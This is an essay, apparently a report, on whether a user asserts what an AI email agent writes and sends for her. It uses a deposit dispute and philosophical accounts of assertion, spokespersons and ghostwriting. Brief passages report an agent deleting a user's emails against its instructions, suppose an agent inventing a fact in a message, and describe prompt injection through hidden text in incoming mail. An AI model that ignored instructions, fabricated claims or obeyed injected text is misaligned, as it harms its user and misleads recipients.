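# Who asserts when an AI agent writes to others on someone's behalf

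## What happens when an AI agent writes to someone on your behalf?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a task and can send messages itself. By June 2026, OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT could send mail through a user's own account. In August, according to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, Anthropic's assistant Claude could do the same in Gmail.

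The people who receive these messages never chose to deal with the software. Many of the messages state facts, such as that a payment has gone out or that a repair is complete. A person who states a fact ordinarily asserts it, which means she presents it as true and others may hold her to it. When an AI agent writes and sends the message, it is much less clear who is making the assertion. It might be the person who set the task, the company in whose name the message went out, the agent itself, or nobody.

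In this report, the *user* is the person who gives an AI agent its task, and the *provider* is the company that makes or runs the agent, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A *deploying company* uses an AI agent to write to others in the company's name. The *recipient* is the outside party who gets the message. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the message is sent, and a *proxy* is anyone who speaks for a principal, as a press officer does. Verbs like "reads" and "drafts" describe what the software does and leave open whether it acts intentionally.

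### From instruction to inbox

Ana has moved out of a rented flat and wants her deposit back from her former landlord, Ben. She types a request to an AI agent that has access to her email. The provider has already given the model behind the agent general rules about how to behave, and a company that deploys the product, or anyone else who adapts it, can add more instructions. For example, sample instructions in OpenAI's *GPT Action Library*, a guide for people who connect ChatGPT to Gmail, describe the model as an email assistant and list "drafting or sending pre-written responses" among its tasks. Someone can use the finished product without ever seeing those instructions.

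A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to read or send email. The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool requires, then ordinary software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as text. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists among its tools `search_threads` and `get_message` for reading, `create_draft` for composing, and `send_message`, `reply` and `forward` for sending. In Ana's case, the AI agent might search her mail for "cleaning", open an exchange with a cleaning firm and read the attached receipt. Claude can open attachments of up to about 12 MB, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, and within Google's services it can reach only the account the user has connected.

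The model then drafts the body of the email from its standing instructions, Ana's request, any records it has opened, and patterns it learned in training. No step so far ensures that a record supports each sentence. The software may send an email containing false information, and according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, the recipient is highly likely to discover the mistake before the user does.

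Whether anyone reads the draft first depends on a setting. By default, Claude asks the user to approve each email. In Auto mode, it can send an email without asking unless an automated check flags it as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. On its plans for organisations, the account's owners decide whether members may skip approval. With approval off, Claude can send a reply "sight-unseen", as 9to5Google put it in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists a range of permissions from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI marks "Allow all actions" as carrying elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide settings, though a user may find it for an individual app. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* says that a user who schedules a task in advance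 may be offline when it runs and unable to stop it.

A person can also approve a message without reading it. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter clicked "Details" to see the exact email before clicking "Allow", but someone in a hurry could skip the first click. In iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature*, the dialog displayed exactly what ChatGPT was about to send, which makes reading easier but doesn't ensure it.

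The email then goes out from Ana's account and appears in her Sent folder like any other, so the "From" line shows her name and address, and any signature is hers too. When a company deploys the agent, the message carries the company's name in the same way.

By this point the parties have seen different things. Ana has seen her request, but she has seen the email only if she opened the draft. The provider wrote general instructions without mentioning Ana or Ben, and no step in the process shows the email to its employees. A deploying company that lets messages go out without approval knows little more than the provider about any particular message. Ben sees a sentence with Ana's name under it, but he cannot see her request, the receipt or the approval setting.

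### What makes a sentence an assertion

Suppose the email contains the sentence "The flat was professionally cleaned on 3 June." Someone can write or say this sentence without asserting it. Ana could put it inside a conditional, "If the flat was professionally cleaned on 3 June, I should get the full deposit", which leaves open whether any cleaners came. An actor could say it on stage. The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of an utterance from its *force*, the quality by which a speaker puts the content forward as true. J. L. Austin later developed the idea into a general theory of speech acts, the things people do in speaking, such as asking, warning and promising. Philosophers still disagree about what must accompany words to give them the force of an assertion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* surveys many answers.

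An old answer is that an assertion expresses a belief. The simplest version, on which the speaker's belief helps cause the utterance, cannot account for lies, since a liar asserts what she does not believe. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish hold that a speaker expresses a belief when she intends the hearer to take her words as a reason to think she holds it, and a liar does intend that. Stonewalling is harder for their view to explain, because the speaker repeats her claim with no hope of convincing anyone of anything. Max Black and Donald Davidson suggested, more loosely, that an asserter represents herself as believing what she says. That seems to cover stonewalling, but they still have to explain in what sense an actor on stage does not represent himself as believing his lines. Applying any of these theories to an email involves looking for somebody who has the belief, or who wants the reader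 to think so.

Other philosophers explain assertion in terms of *commitment*. On their view, someone who asserts a claim becomes open to challenge, and to blame if the claim is false or groundless. C. S. Peirce took as his model the affidavit, in which a man swears to something before a magistrate and so ensures that he will suffer if it is untrue. Peirce thought that everyday assertion works the same way with unwritten stakes, chiefly the speaker's reputation for truthfulness. Shapiro, in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, calls this a liability account and argues that liability alone leaves something out. A detective who declares that he will eat his hat if Smith is innocent has exposed himself to a penalty, but if someone asks him what points to Smith's guilt, it is not clear that he owes an answer beyond "Just wait and you'll see."

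Someone who asserts something does seem to have an obligation to answer for it. In Robert Brandom's account, which Shapiro finds more defensible, this obligation is part of what asserting is. The asserter must respond to appropriate challenges by giving reasons, rebutting the challenge or withdrawing the claim. The assertion also entitles hearers to repeat the claim and refer challenges back to the asserter. If Ana has asserted that cleaners came on 3 June, Ben can tell his accountant so, and when the accountant asks how he knows, he can refer her to Ana. He can do this until Ana retracts the claim.

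Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. An utterance counts as an assertion because the rule applies to it, even if the speaker breaks the rule, so a groundless assertion is faulty but still an assertion. Part of his evidence is that someone who tells a lottery ticket-holder "Your ticket did not win", purely because the odds were long, seems to have spoken improperly even though she is almost certainly right. Similarly, if a language model wrote that Ana's flat had a professional clean just because departing tenants often arrange one, the sentence would break Williamson's rule even if it were true.

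Williamson's critics propose weaker rules, which require only truth, only good reasons or only belief. They disagree with him most visibly about honest mistakes. Suppose the cleaning firm issued a receipt but its staff never came, and Ana, relying on the receipt, tells Ben that they did. Williamson has to say that she broke his rule, though reasonably, whereas she did not break a rule that requires only good reasons.

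Experiments on ordinary speakers first seemed to favour Williamson. John Turri asked participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex among her watches, and most said she should not tell a guest that she has one. Markus Kneer then tried several wordings, including whether a speaker "is permitted" to make such a claim, and large majorities approved of well-founded claims that happened to be false. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which Turri's participants had understood as referring to what would serve Maria's aims. When they changed the materials to make clear that the question was about what the norms allow, the answers favoured the rule about good reasons. The matter is unsettled, but the evidence currently leans towards treating a false but well-supported claim as a proper assertion.

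The commitment account is the most useful starting point for messages from AI agents. It defines an assertion as a speech act that presents something as true and makes the asserter answerable for its truth. One reason to prefer it is that an account of assertion has to cover companies as well as Ana, and a company's beliefs are hard to identify. Deborah Tollefsen compared definitions of individual assertion to see which would extend best to groups, and chose commitment. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, also favors commitment, and proposes that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true, thereby committing itself to it. The choice of account affects the answer, because anyone who thinks that assertion also requires a belief, or an intention to be believed, is more likely to conclude that nobody asserted what a given email says.

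### Animator, author and principal

To work out who asserted something, we usually ask who the speaker was, and the word "speaker" can cover several roles. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) distinguished three. The *animator* produces the words, and Goffman describes it as "a body engaged in acoustic activity", sometimes together with a loudspeaker or telephone. The *author* chose the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish, someone "who is committed to what the words say".

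In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, so they are easy to miss. Institutions divide them among different people. A clerk who reads a deposition aloud animates a text that someone else composed and takes no position of his own. At an international conference, the audience may hear an interpreter while the politician on the podium commits himself to a speech composed by a speechwriter, who can disagree with all of it.

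An AI agent easily fits the first role, the animator. Goffman treats the animator as a node in a communication system and denies that it is a social role in the full sense, so software can be an animator whether or not it has a mind. The agent's fit with the second role, the author, is less clear, because Goffman's author is "someone" who selects sentiments as well as words. The agent does select in a functional sense. It chooses what to use from Ana's mailbox and what to say of everything a tenant might say to a landlord, and it produces a sentence about cleaning on a particular date that no human picked. A reader who reserves authorship for people may prefer to say that the message has no author.

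Composing a sentence does not by itself commit the composer to it. Speechwriters are capable of commitment, but they don't commit themselves to a claim just by writing it into someone else's speech. So an AI agent can be the animator and author of an email while someone else, or no one, is the principal. Marsili assigns the roles similarly for organisations, where the spokesperson is the animator and may also be the author, and the group is always the principal.

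"Principal" has two senses here, and the same person normally fits both. Goffman's principal is the person committed to the words. In the wider sense, which the word on its own will have from here on, a principal is the person on whose behalf a message is sent. Ana is clearly the principal of the email to Ben in the wider sense, but whether the email commits her is in dispute. Goffman adds that a principal always speaks in some capacity, and that the choice of capacity gives the recipient a matching one. Ana's email addresses Ben as a landlord who holds a deposit, so what he does in response to the sentence may have financial consequences.

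### Six versions of a message

The answer may depend on how the email came about, so it helps to compare several cases. In the first five, Ben receives the sentence "The flat was professionally cleaned on 3 June."

1. Ana dictated the sentence, and the AI agent sent it as she gave it.
2. The AI agent drafted the sentence, and Ana read it and sent it.
3. Ana said only "get my deposit back". The AI agent found the cleaner's receipt, composed the message and sent it without her seeing it.
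4. Ana gave the same instruction, and again did not see the message, but there was no receipt. The AI agent invented the cleaning.
5. Ana had told the AI agent not to contact Ben. It wrote to him anyway.
6. The letting company's AI agent writes to Ana, "The inspection found damage costing £240." No employee has seen the message.

In version 1 the AI agent is only an animator, much like a typist. In version 2 it also chooses the words, and Ana makes them her own by reading and sending them, which philosophers would call *adoption*. A user who clicks "Allow" without opening the draft falls somewhere between versions 2 and 3.

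Ana does exactly the same thing in versions 3 and 4. If she is answerable for the message in one but not the other, the difference has to come from the receipt or from some limit on what she had authorized the AI agent to say.

Real software does act against instructions, as in Version 5. Engadget reports that an AI agent called OpenClaw ignored its instructions and deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. An outsider can cause something similar by hiding text in an incoming email, which the model then treats as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection.

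In Version 6, Ana is now the recipient and the principal is an organisation. There may be no individual who set this particular task. Ana stands to lose £240 if the letting company acts on the sentence.

Ben cannot tell the first five versions apart, because the same words reach him from the same address with the same name at the bottom. Who asserted the sentence, if anyone did, is therefore a separate question from what Ben may rely on. The first may depend on facts he cannot see, such as whether Ana opened a draft. The second is whether he has good grounds for believing the message, or the standing to hold someone to account if it is false. Answering one does not automatically answer the other. People have good grounds for believing many things that nobody asserted, such as the temperature shown on a thermometer, and when a notorious liar asserts something, they have very little reason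 to believe it even though they have someone to blame if it is false. The question about assertion is the older of the two in this setting, since it first arose with human proxies. On Kirk Ludwig's account of spokespersons, a principal asserts something *through* the person who speaks for it, and an AI agent can be compared with such a spokesperson.

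## How does a spokesperson's statement become the principal's assertion?

In March 2017, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones during the 2016 election campaign. Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, replied that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. A reporter for the fact-checking site Politifact wrote that Obama had asserted this "through his spokesperson". This is an ordinary way to describe what happened, even though Lewis delivered the words.

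In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig uses this case to explain how one person's words can commit another. He sees it as an instance of what he calls *proxy agency*. If a woman abroad gives a friend power of attorney, and the friend signs the closing papers on her house, the woman has sold the house. When a company's lawyers file for bankruptcy on its behalf, the company has filed, not the lawyers.

### Rooks, banknotes and notaries

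Ludwig starts with the rules that make such things possible. Traffic laws regulate something people would do anyway, but chess wouldn't exist without its rules. Philosophers call rules of this second sort *constitutive*. Ludwig thinks there is a simple explanation for how they make a new kind of action possible. The rules describe a pattern of moves, and playing chess means following that pattern on purpose. Two people who had never heard of chess might push bits of wood around in exactly the same pattern by accident, but they wouldn't be playing chess. Traffic laws become constitutive too if we define "legal driving" as driving that follows them.

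The rules of chess specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook. Two players therefore have to settle on the same objects for the same roles, and a bottle cap will do if both intend to play with it as a rook. Ludwig, following the philosopher John Searle, calls being a rook a *status function*, meaning a function that a thing can perform only because the people involved accept that it has the function. A $20 bill, for example, buys nothing unless people are prepared to treat it as money, whereas a gun fires whatever anyone thinks of it. People don't have to agree explicitly, as long as they are ready to use the same things in the same roles when they deal with one another.

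A person can have a status function as well. Ludwig calls such a function a *status role* if the person must knowingly exercise her own agency in it, as a judge must. Someone in a status role can often give a status function to something else. When a notary stamps an agreement, for example, it becomes official for everyone who deals with it later.

A spokesperson also has a status role. What she says in that role has the function of committing her principal as if he had made the assertion himself. Ludwig gives three conditions for this to work:

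1. The principal has authorised the proxy to speak on his behalf.
2. The audience is in on the general arrangement. It understands what a spokesperson is for, and accepts both the practice and some procedure for appointing one.
3. The audience knows that this particular proxy has the principal's authority.

On Ludwig's account, the audience matters as well as the principal and the proxy, because assertion is something a speaker and a hearer do together. The speaker produces certain words on the condition that something is the case, and the hearer pays attention to find out what that condition is. In his example, the sexton of a Boston church put one lantern in the belfry to tell Paul Revere that the British were coming by land. Someone who didn't know the code would just have seen a light. A spokesperson adds another person to this joint activity, so the audience has to know whose words to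 attend to and whom they are spoken for. Ludwig (2017) states in *Proxy Agency* that the group's announcement succeeds only if the audience recognises that the spokesperson is acting in her role.

### Four senses of "assert"

If Obama had denied the charge at his own press conference, he would have asserted the denial in the basic sense of the word. Ludwig holds that assertion in this sense, like smiling, is something a person does without another agent in between. We use the word in a different sense when we say that Obama asserted something through Lewis. Obama didn't need to say anything at the time, and a principal can even be "asleep, unconscious, or dead" when the spokesperson speaks. Obama contributed by appointing Lewis and settling the message, much as a general contributes to what his army does by giving it orders.

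Lewis asserted the denial in a third sense, *on behalf of* Obama. He wasn't speaking in his own voice, but Ludwig says the act is "not like singing in the shower", because its point in the conversation is to represent Obama as taking a certain position.

The fourth sense applies to groups. Ludwig denies that a chess club is an agent over and above its members, so there is no separate speaker for the club's spokesperson to stand in for. When she announces a tournament, the members commit themselves to treating what she said as true when they make plans as the club.

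These acts also differ in what makes them sincere. An ordinary speaker is sincere if she believes what she says. The same goes for a principal who speaks through someone else, so Obama was sincere if he believed that nobody had ordered the surveillance. To be sincere, Lewis needed only to believe that he was asserting what Obama wanted to assert through him.

A group is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting in accordance with its announcement. Ludwig uses an example to show why sincerity can't depend on the members' beliefs. A chess club will meet at the library if it is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are good enough. A third of the members think it isn't central, another third think the time is inconvenient, and the rest think the facilities are poor. Two thirds of the members accept each criterion, so if the club votes on the criteria separately, its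 official position is that the library meets all three. The club can sincerely announce this even though no member believes it.

It follows that a proxy who disbelieves the message isn't lying. Ludwig discusses a spokesman for Richard Nixon who denied that the decision about a Mr Fitzgerald had ever come before the President. The spokesman may have thought the denial was false. But if Nixon wanted him to say it, the spokesman met the sincerity condition for his own act, and if Nixon knew it was false, the lie was Nixon's. Nobody expects a spokesperson to believe what she says for her principal, or to have evidence for it.

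This seems right about who the liar is. The spokesman may still have done something wrong, since people can be at fault for knowingly helping someone deceive. But Ludwig's argument requires only that helping a liar is different from lying.

If the proxy's opinion of the message doesn't affect whether the principal asserted it sincerely, we can ask what Ana has asserted without deciding whether the language model acting as her proxy believes that cleaners came to her flat. Ludwig's account still requires a proxy that can hold a status role and have beliefs about what the principal wants, and whether software can do both is a separate question.

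### The gist and the wording

In the simplest case, a spokesperson repeats a prepared statement, as Lewis did. Most spokespersons have to answer unanticipated questions in their own words, and Ludwig compares them to ghostwriters. But a principal who doesn't know what his spokesperson is about to say can't intend her to say exactly that.

Ludwig's solution is that the principal asserts only what he intended to convey and whatever follows straightforwardly from it. In February 2015 the television host Chris Matthews asked Marie Harf, a spokeswoman for the US State Department, how better job opportunities would help to defeat the Islamic State, as she had said they would. She began, "I think there's a few stages here", and said that the present stage was to take the group's leaders and fighters off the battlefield. A journalist could fairly write that the Obama administration had asserted,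 through a spokesperson, that it had a plan in several stages and that this was the first. But it would be absurd to write that the administration had asserted that Marie Harf thinks there are a few stages. The principal asserts the gist of the statement but not the details of its wording, which are the spokesperson's own. Ludwig calls the dividing line the level of "definiteness" of the principal's intention, and he lets a principal disavow whatever falls below it.

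He finds support for this in how reporters write. When they attribute a statement directly to a principal, they often quote its exact words, as the Politifact reporter did, which signals that the principal approved the text. When a spokesperson improvises at a press conference, they usually report what she said and don't mention the principal. But reporters may have other reasons for being careful, such as avoiding complaints, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

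Other kinds of proxy agency work differently, which suggests an objection to Ludwig's view. Ludwig says that if an investor gives someone power of attorney over his portfolio and lets her use her own judgement, he counts as buying the particular shares she picks, though not intentionally. One could similarly say that the principal asserts the spokesperson's exact sentence, but unintentionally. Ludwig considers this in *What are Group Speech Acts?* (2020) and replies that the word "say" may not fit, because we think of saying that something is so as involving an intention to say it. Someone who cares mainly about who is answerable might not find this point about word use decisive.

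Ludwig allows an exception when a group authorises its spokesperson to make policy as well as explain it. The group then counts as asserting what she says, even if it never intended anything of the kind. An individual can do something similar through a lawyer, and Ludwig's model for this is a general power of attorney. So a principal can authorise a proxy only to convey a position he already has, or also to decide what his position will be. In the first case, his intention limits what he counts as asserting through the proxy.

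### A spokesperson nobody will listen to

Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, thinks that Ludwig's account gives the audience too much power. She is responding to an earlier paper in which Ludwig compared a spokesperson whom the audience rejects to a royal seal that nobody else accepts. She imagines a police chief in an almost universally sexist community who alone can name the spokesperson for a murder investigation. He appoints Jane, the first woman to hold the job. The community finds this unacceptable and refuses to listen to anything she says.

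Lackey is confident that Jane still asserts things on behalf of the department, because the department's rules gave the chief the power to appoint her and he used it. She compares Jane to a woman who tells her partner that she doesn't want to have sex. If he ignores her, she has still said it, and he has wronged her by not listening. Lackey also points out that, on Ludwig's view, it seems a statement that wasn't the department's when Jane made it could become the department's years later, just because the community had become less sexist.

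Jane's colleagues might reject her as well. Ludwig argued that anyone who joins an organisation accepts its roles and procedures. Lackey replies with the example of a recruit who joins the police to undermine its sexist policies. He is a member like any other, but it is hard to see any sense in which he accepts its roles and procedures. She concludes that a spokesperson needs authority, which others need not accept. She lists agreement as one source of authority, along with others such as tradition, a lack of objection over time, and even seizure.

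Ludwig replies that Lackey considers too small a group. The police department is part of a legal system, which gives the chief the power to appoint Jane. The people who sustain that system include courts, officials and citizens far beyond the hostile community. Jane's colleagues may resent her, but they know she has the job, and by refusing to cooperate with her they fail in their own roles. As Ludwig says in *Proxy Assertion*, laws remain laws even when some people ignore them.

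Ludwig also considers a case in which everyone rejects the spokesperson. He imagines a village whose rules allow a woman to be police spokesperson. A woman gets the post more or less by accident, and everyone, including the chief, refuses to accept her. They adopt a man by common consent, and he speaks for the police from then on. Ludwig says she is the spokesperson "by rule" but the man is the spokesperson in fact. He compares the case to someone laying out a set of objects as chess pieces and finding nobody willing to play. That person can insist that the objects are chess pieces, but they can't function as chess pieces until someone joins in.

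I think the two are closer than they first appear, because Lackey makes a similar concession about kings. She says a king with the legal authority to speak for his nation keeps it even if his subjects are thoroughly discontented. But with enough opposition, it could become indeterminate whether he speaks for them, and if they dismantle the monarchy, he no longer does. So both philosophers think authority can survive a hostile audience but not the collapse of the surrounding institution. They still disagree about whether authority consists in acceptance or whether acceptance is only one of the things that can produce it.

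Jane's case also differs from Ben's in a way that matters for Ana's email. Jane's audience knows who she is and whom she represents, but is unwilling to listen. Her role exists despite that because a wider community accepts it. However, that community's acceptance can't make a listener aware that a spokesperson is involved if he doesn't already know, so Ludwig's reply doesn't change his third condition.

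### What stands behind an AI agent?

When Ana tells an AI agent to recover her deposit, its appointment doesn't rest on anything as solid as a legal system. Agency law covers people who act for others, but *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes a definition under which the person who acts for a principal must agree to do so, and contrasts this with software, which doesn't agree to anything. A court might still hold Ana to what the software sent, but it would need a basis other than the mutual consent that makes a human being her legal representative.

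New conventions could fill the gap. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that AI agents visiting websites should declare whom they represent, at what scale and for what purpose. If agents routinely did this, website operators would know that they were dealing with a proxy and whose proxy it was, which is roughly what Ludwig's audience conditions require. However, the proposal is about access to websites, so it would not give a landlord the same information about an email from an agent.

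The norms behind an authorisation can be informal, like those of games and social customs, as Garcia-Godinez (2026) points out in *Proxy Responsibility*. Ludwig gives the example of the Paris mob, which appointed a spokesperson to negotiate with the governor of the Bastille. People could therefore come to treat AI agents as spokespersons without legislation, provided that enough people understood and accepted the arrangement.

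*Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of such an arrangement in face-to-face discussions. Its sixteen participants wore mixed-reality headsets that showed a virtual character called Bob at the table. A participant who was reluctant to raise a point could select it privately, and Bob would raise his hand and say it. On three observed occasions, several people went on to discuss Bob's point over a number of turns. The participants had all used the system, so they could understand that Bob was speaking for someone in the room. But Bob, by design, didn't name the person, so the others had no particular person to hold to what he said. People seem able to set up a working way of speaking through software quite quickly, but this doesn't necessarily commit anyone to what the software says.

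People normally hold the owner of an email account to the messages that come from it. But this practice grew up around people who write and send their own messages, so when Ben accepts an email from Ana's address as hers, he is not accepting a piece of software as her proxy. The case is easier for companies. A company can't write its own messages, so a tenant who gets one from a letting company already expects that somebody or something produced it on the company's behalf. Ludwig treats press releases and website postings as close relatives of the spokesperson for this reason, though in his examples an authorised person makes or directs the posting behind the scenes.

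### Ana's email, if Ben thinks she wrote it

In version 1 Ana dictated the sentence about the cleaning, so she authorised and intended every word of it, and the first condition holds. Ben presumably understands that people sometimes communicate through others, so we can grant the second. The third fails because he thinks Ana wrote the email herself and doesn't know that a proxy is involved.

The failure is harmless in this version because Ana doesn't need a proxy to assert the sentence. Ludwig distinguishes a spokesperson from a letter or a tape recording, and one of his tests is what the word "I" refers to. If Kevin Lewis had said that "neither I nor any White House official under me" had ordered surveillance, his listeners would have taken him to be talking about himself. If Ana's email had said "I had the flat cleaned", Ben would have correctly taken "I" to mean Ana. Ana is making the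 assertion herself, with the AI agent as her typist.

Version 3 is harder because Ana said only "get my deposit back" and never saw the email. Her instruction, together with a setting that lets the software send mail unsupervised, plausibly authorises it to ask Ben for the deposit and argue for its return. So the first condition holds, at least for the gist of the email, and we could say that Ana claims through the AI agent that Ben owes her the money. This reasoning doesn't clearly extend to the sentence about the cleaning, which is far more specific than anything we know she had in mind and doesn't follow from her being owed a deposit.

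Giving the AI agent access to her mailbox, which contained the receipt, doesn't mean that Ana briefed it, because handing over your papers is different from telling someone what you want to say. Her mailbox may well contain things she would never want her landlord to hear, and access alone doesn't distinguish those from what she wants said. If Ana gave the agent something like a general power of attorney, so that it could decide for her what her case would be, then Ludwig's exception would make the sentence hers. A user could grant that much authority, but four words typed into an assistant are weak evidence that she did. The test also gives the same result for version 4, where there was no receipt, because Ana's intention is the same.

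The second condition is doubtful in version 3. Ben knows about spokespersons, and he may have read that AI agents can send email, but there is no settled practice of treating what an agent writes as its user's commitment.

The third condition clearly isn't met, because Ben thinks he is reading Ana's own words and so isn't attending to a proxy acting in a role. On Ludwig's account, Ana has therefore not asserted through the AI agent that the flat was professionally cleaned, and she would not have done so even if her authorisation had covered the sentence.

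That result is uncomfortable. We tell an audience about a spokesperson so that it will treat the principal as committed, and Ben already treats Ana as committed, probably more firmly than he would if he knew about the software. It would be strange if she escaped the commitment because the email looked like one of hers. We could avoid this by dropping the third condition whenever the audience's mistake leads it to the right principal. Lackey would presumably not object, since she thinks a spokesperson's authority doesn't depend on whether the audience recognises it. However, her account is about groups and requires a spokesperson who has intentions.

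Dropping the condition would help Ben less than it might seem. The sentence about the cleaning would still be more specific than anything Ana intended. He also believes that she considered the sentence and put her name to it, but in version 3 she did neither.

Ludwig's comparison with ghostwriters suggests another way to look at the case. Readers can hold a politician to what her memoir says even if they have no idea that someone else wrote it. But the politician has normally had the chance to read the manuscript and has agreed to publish it under her name, whereas Ana never saw the email.

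## Does the user assert a message that the AI agent composed?

A ghostwriter composes text that someone else presents as their own. The audience has no contact with the ghostwriter, and "I" in the text refers to the person whose name appears on it. A spokesperson speaks to the audience directly and refers to the person she represents as "he" or "she". In these respects, Ana's email to Ben is much more like a ghostwritten letter than a press statement.

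Ludwig requires the audience to know about a spokesperson, but readers of a ghostwritten memoir don't need to know about the ghostwriter. So Ben's ignorance of the AI agent needn't prevent Ana from asserting what the email says, provided that she did enough to adopt a message she never saw.

### Credit and answerability

Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, surveyed twenty speechwriters, including writers for several prime ministers. In their work, they assumed that the speech belongs to the speaker. One, who wrote for the vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, said that nobody should deliver a speech without entirely endorsing it. The Swedish prime minister's speechwriter said that the prime minister speaks up if a draft doesn't express what he wants to say.

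Respondents also said whether they would write a speech that went against their own convictions. Most of the political speechwriters would. One American business speechwriter, an atheist, had written a closing that invoked God and didn't mind, because the thoughts were the speaker's. Others would refuse to write for a tobacco company, but a writer can turn down a client and still accept that the words would be the client's. The survey covered only writers, who have a stake in defending their trade, so it is better evidence of how they understand their role than of how carefully speakers read the drafts.

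In 1961 Ernest Bormann called ghostwriting a deception akin to plagiarism, because a ghostwritten speech doesn't represent the speaker's own ability. Most of the speechwriters rejected this, and one called it "ridiculous". But even if Bormann was right, the deception is about who composed the words. A minister who reads out a false unemployment figure asserts it, even if she names her speechwriter.

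Ben needs to know whether cleaners came to the flat, not whether Ana can write a good email, so a test of her writing skill would be no use to him. Who made a thing does sometimes matter. Fortune (2026) recounts how a judge decided that a sculptor could honestly accept a limited amount of mechanical help, and had the accused sculptor produce a bust on the spot to prove his skill.

In a more serious example, a drug company hires a writer to produce an article for a medical journal, and a physician who did little or none of the work signs it as a "guest author". Stern and Lemmens (2011) argue in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* that a guest author who claims credit for the article commits legal fraud. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* builds on their argument and adds that guest authors can be liable when a patient's physician relies on an article containing false or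 manipulated data. Authors usually have both credit and responsibility for what they publish, but on these arguments a guest author has to answer for the article's content even though he doesn't deserve credit for it.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports that Porsdam Mann and colleagues find the same asymmetry in writing with AI. Someone who uses such help can be blamed for bad results but doesn't earn matching praise for good ones. According to *I, Robot?* (2025), Draxler and colleagues found that people often claim authorship of AI-generated text even though they don't see themselves as its authors. *AnchoredAI* (2025) adds that participants in a follow-up study were readier to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI system. Ana may therefore feel that the email isn't really hers, and she would be right that she didn't write it, but neither point shows that she isn't answerable for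 it.

### Four ways to send a letter

An executive whose assistant drafts her letters can read a draft and sign it, or she can receive a draft, have time to object, and never look at it. She can also sign a pile of letters unread, or go on holiday and leave the assistant to write and sign in her name. Users of AI agents do all of this too, and it isn't obvious how many of these practices amount to adopting the message as one's own.

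The user most clearly asserts a message the agent composed when they read and approve it, even if they don't check the facts. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) describes students who used AI for professional messages, in roles ranging from correcting their spelling to working out the whole message. At some point along that range, the student goes from writing the text to reviewing what the AI wrote. The students checked whether the message looked like AI and whether it sounded like them, but neither check addresses whether it is true. A student who sends the message on that basis still asserts it, just as someone who passes on a rumour as fact asserts the rumour.

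*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) challenges even this case. It argues that people listening to an assertion want access to the thinking that produced it, a chance to ask follow-up questions, and a speaker who stakes some reputation on the answer. On this view, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it, so sharing it "as though it were written by someone" gives the reader nothing to engage with. But the essay also holds that a person who posts such text can't later dismiss it as unserious if it turns out to be wrong. That makes her answerable for it, which on the commitment account is a large part of asserting. The essay gives good reasons not to adopt text you haven't thought through, but that advice makes sense only if you can adopt it. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that nearly the same complaint would apply to someone who hired a human ghostwriter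 to expand a rough draft.

The executive who could have read a draft but didn't is harder to judge. Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, discusses Kirsten Martin's view that responsibility for an algorithm's output shifts from its developers to its users when users can see and correct the errors. He mentions a news report in which GPT-2, an early language model, described unicorns with four horns. Any English speaker who read the report would notice the mistake. Ana could spot a mistake in her email even more easily, because she knows whether cleaners came to her flat. If she could have read the draft and didn't bother, Ben would have a reason to blame her.

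But the executive can be to blame for missing an error without having made the claim. Having a chance to read a draft doesn't by itself make its claims hers, and while it sits unread on her desk, she hasn't said anything to anyone. If she has agreed that her letters go out at five o'clock unless she objects, her silence does count as adopting them, but only because of the agreement.

Signing a letter unread is different, because the executive does something to a particular text. She doesn't know what the letter says, but she has decided that it goes out as hers, whatever it says. A signature on an unread contract ordinarily binds the signer, and it would be strange if people could avoid answering for letters by not reading them. Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* reports a related worry from the blogger Dan Kennedy about newspaper articles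 by political candidates. A candidate has to speak the words of a speech but might never see an article that appears under her name, and Kennedy thought this made the ghostwritten article worse. The article is still hers, provided that she agreed to put her name to it. If it contained a false statement, saying that she hadn't read it would embarrass her and wouldn't excuse her from answering for the statement.

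A user who clicks "Allow" without opening the draft is like the executive with her pile of letters, so she adopts the email. Her adoption is weaker than if she had read every line, because she knowingly endorses less of it. This affects how harshly we should judge her if the email is false, since she may have been careless in a case where a user who read the draft would have been lying. Both users still have to correct the email or defend it.

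### Binding yourself to words that don't exist yet

The executive on holiday hasn't signed anything. She has given the assistant a standing permission, and the letters that go out under it didn't exist when she gave it. Ana is in the same position in version 3, where she told the AI agent to get her deposit back and had already turned off the setting that would have asked her to approve each email. The case for saying that she asserts the email's contents goes like this:

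1. A person can commit herself to a claim without knowing what the claim is, if she does something that settles which words count as hers.
2. The words don't have to exist yet when she does it.
3. By giving the AI agent the task and letting it send without approval, Ana settles that its emails to Ben about the deposit count as hers.
4. If a statement goes out in someone's name, presents something as true and commits her to its truth, she asserts it.

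It follows that Ana asserts whatever the AI agent tells Ben about the deposit, including that the flat was professionally cleaned on 3 June.

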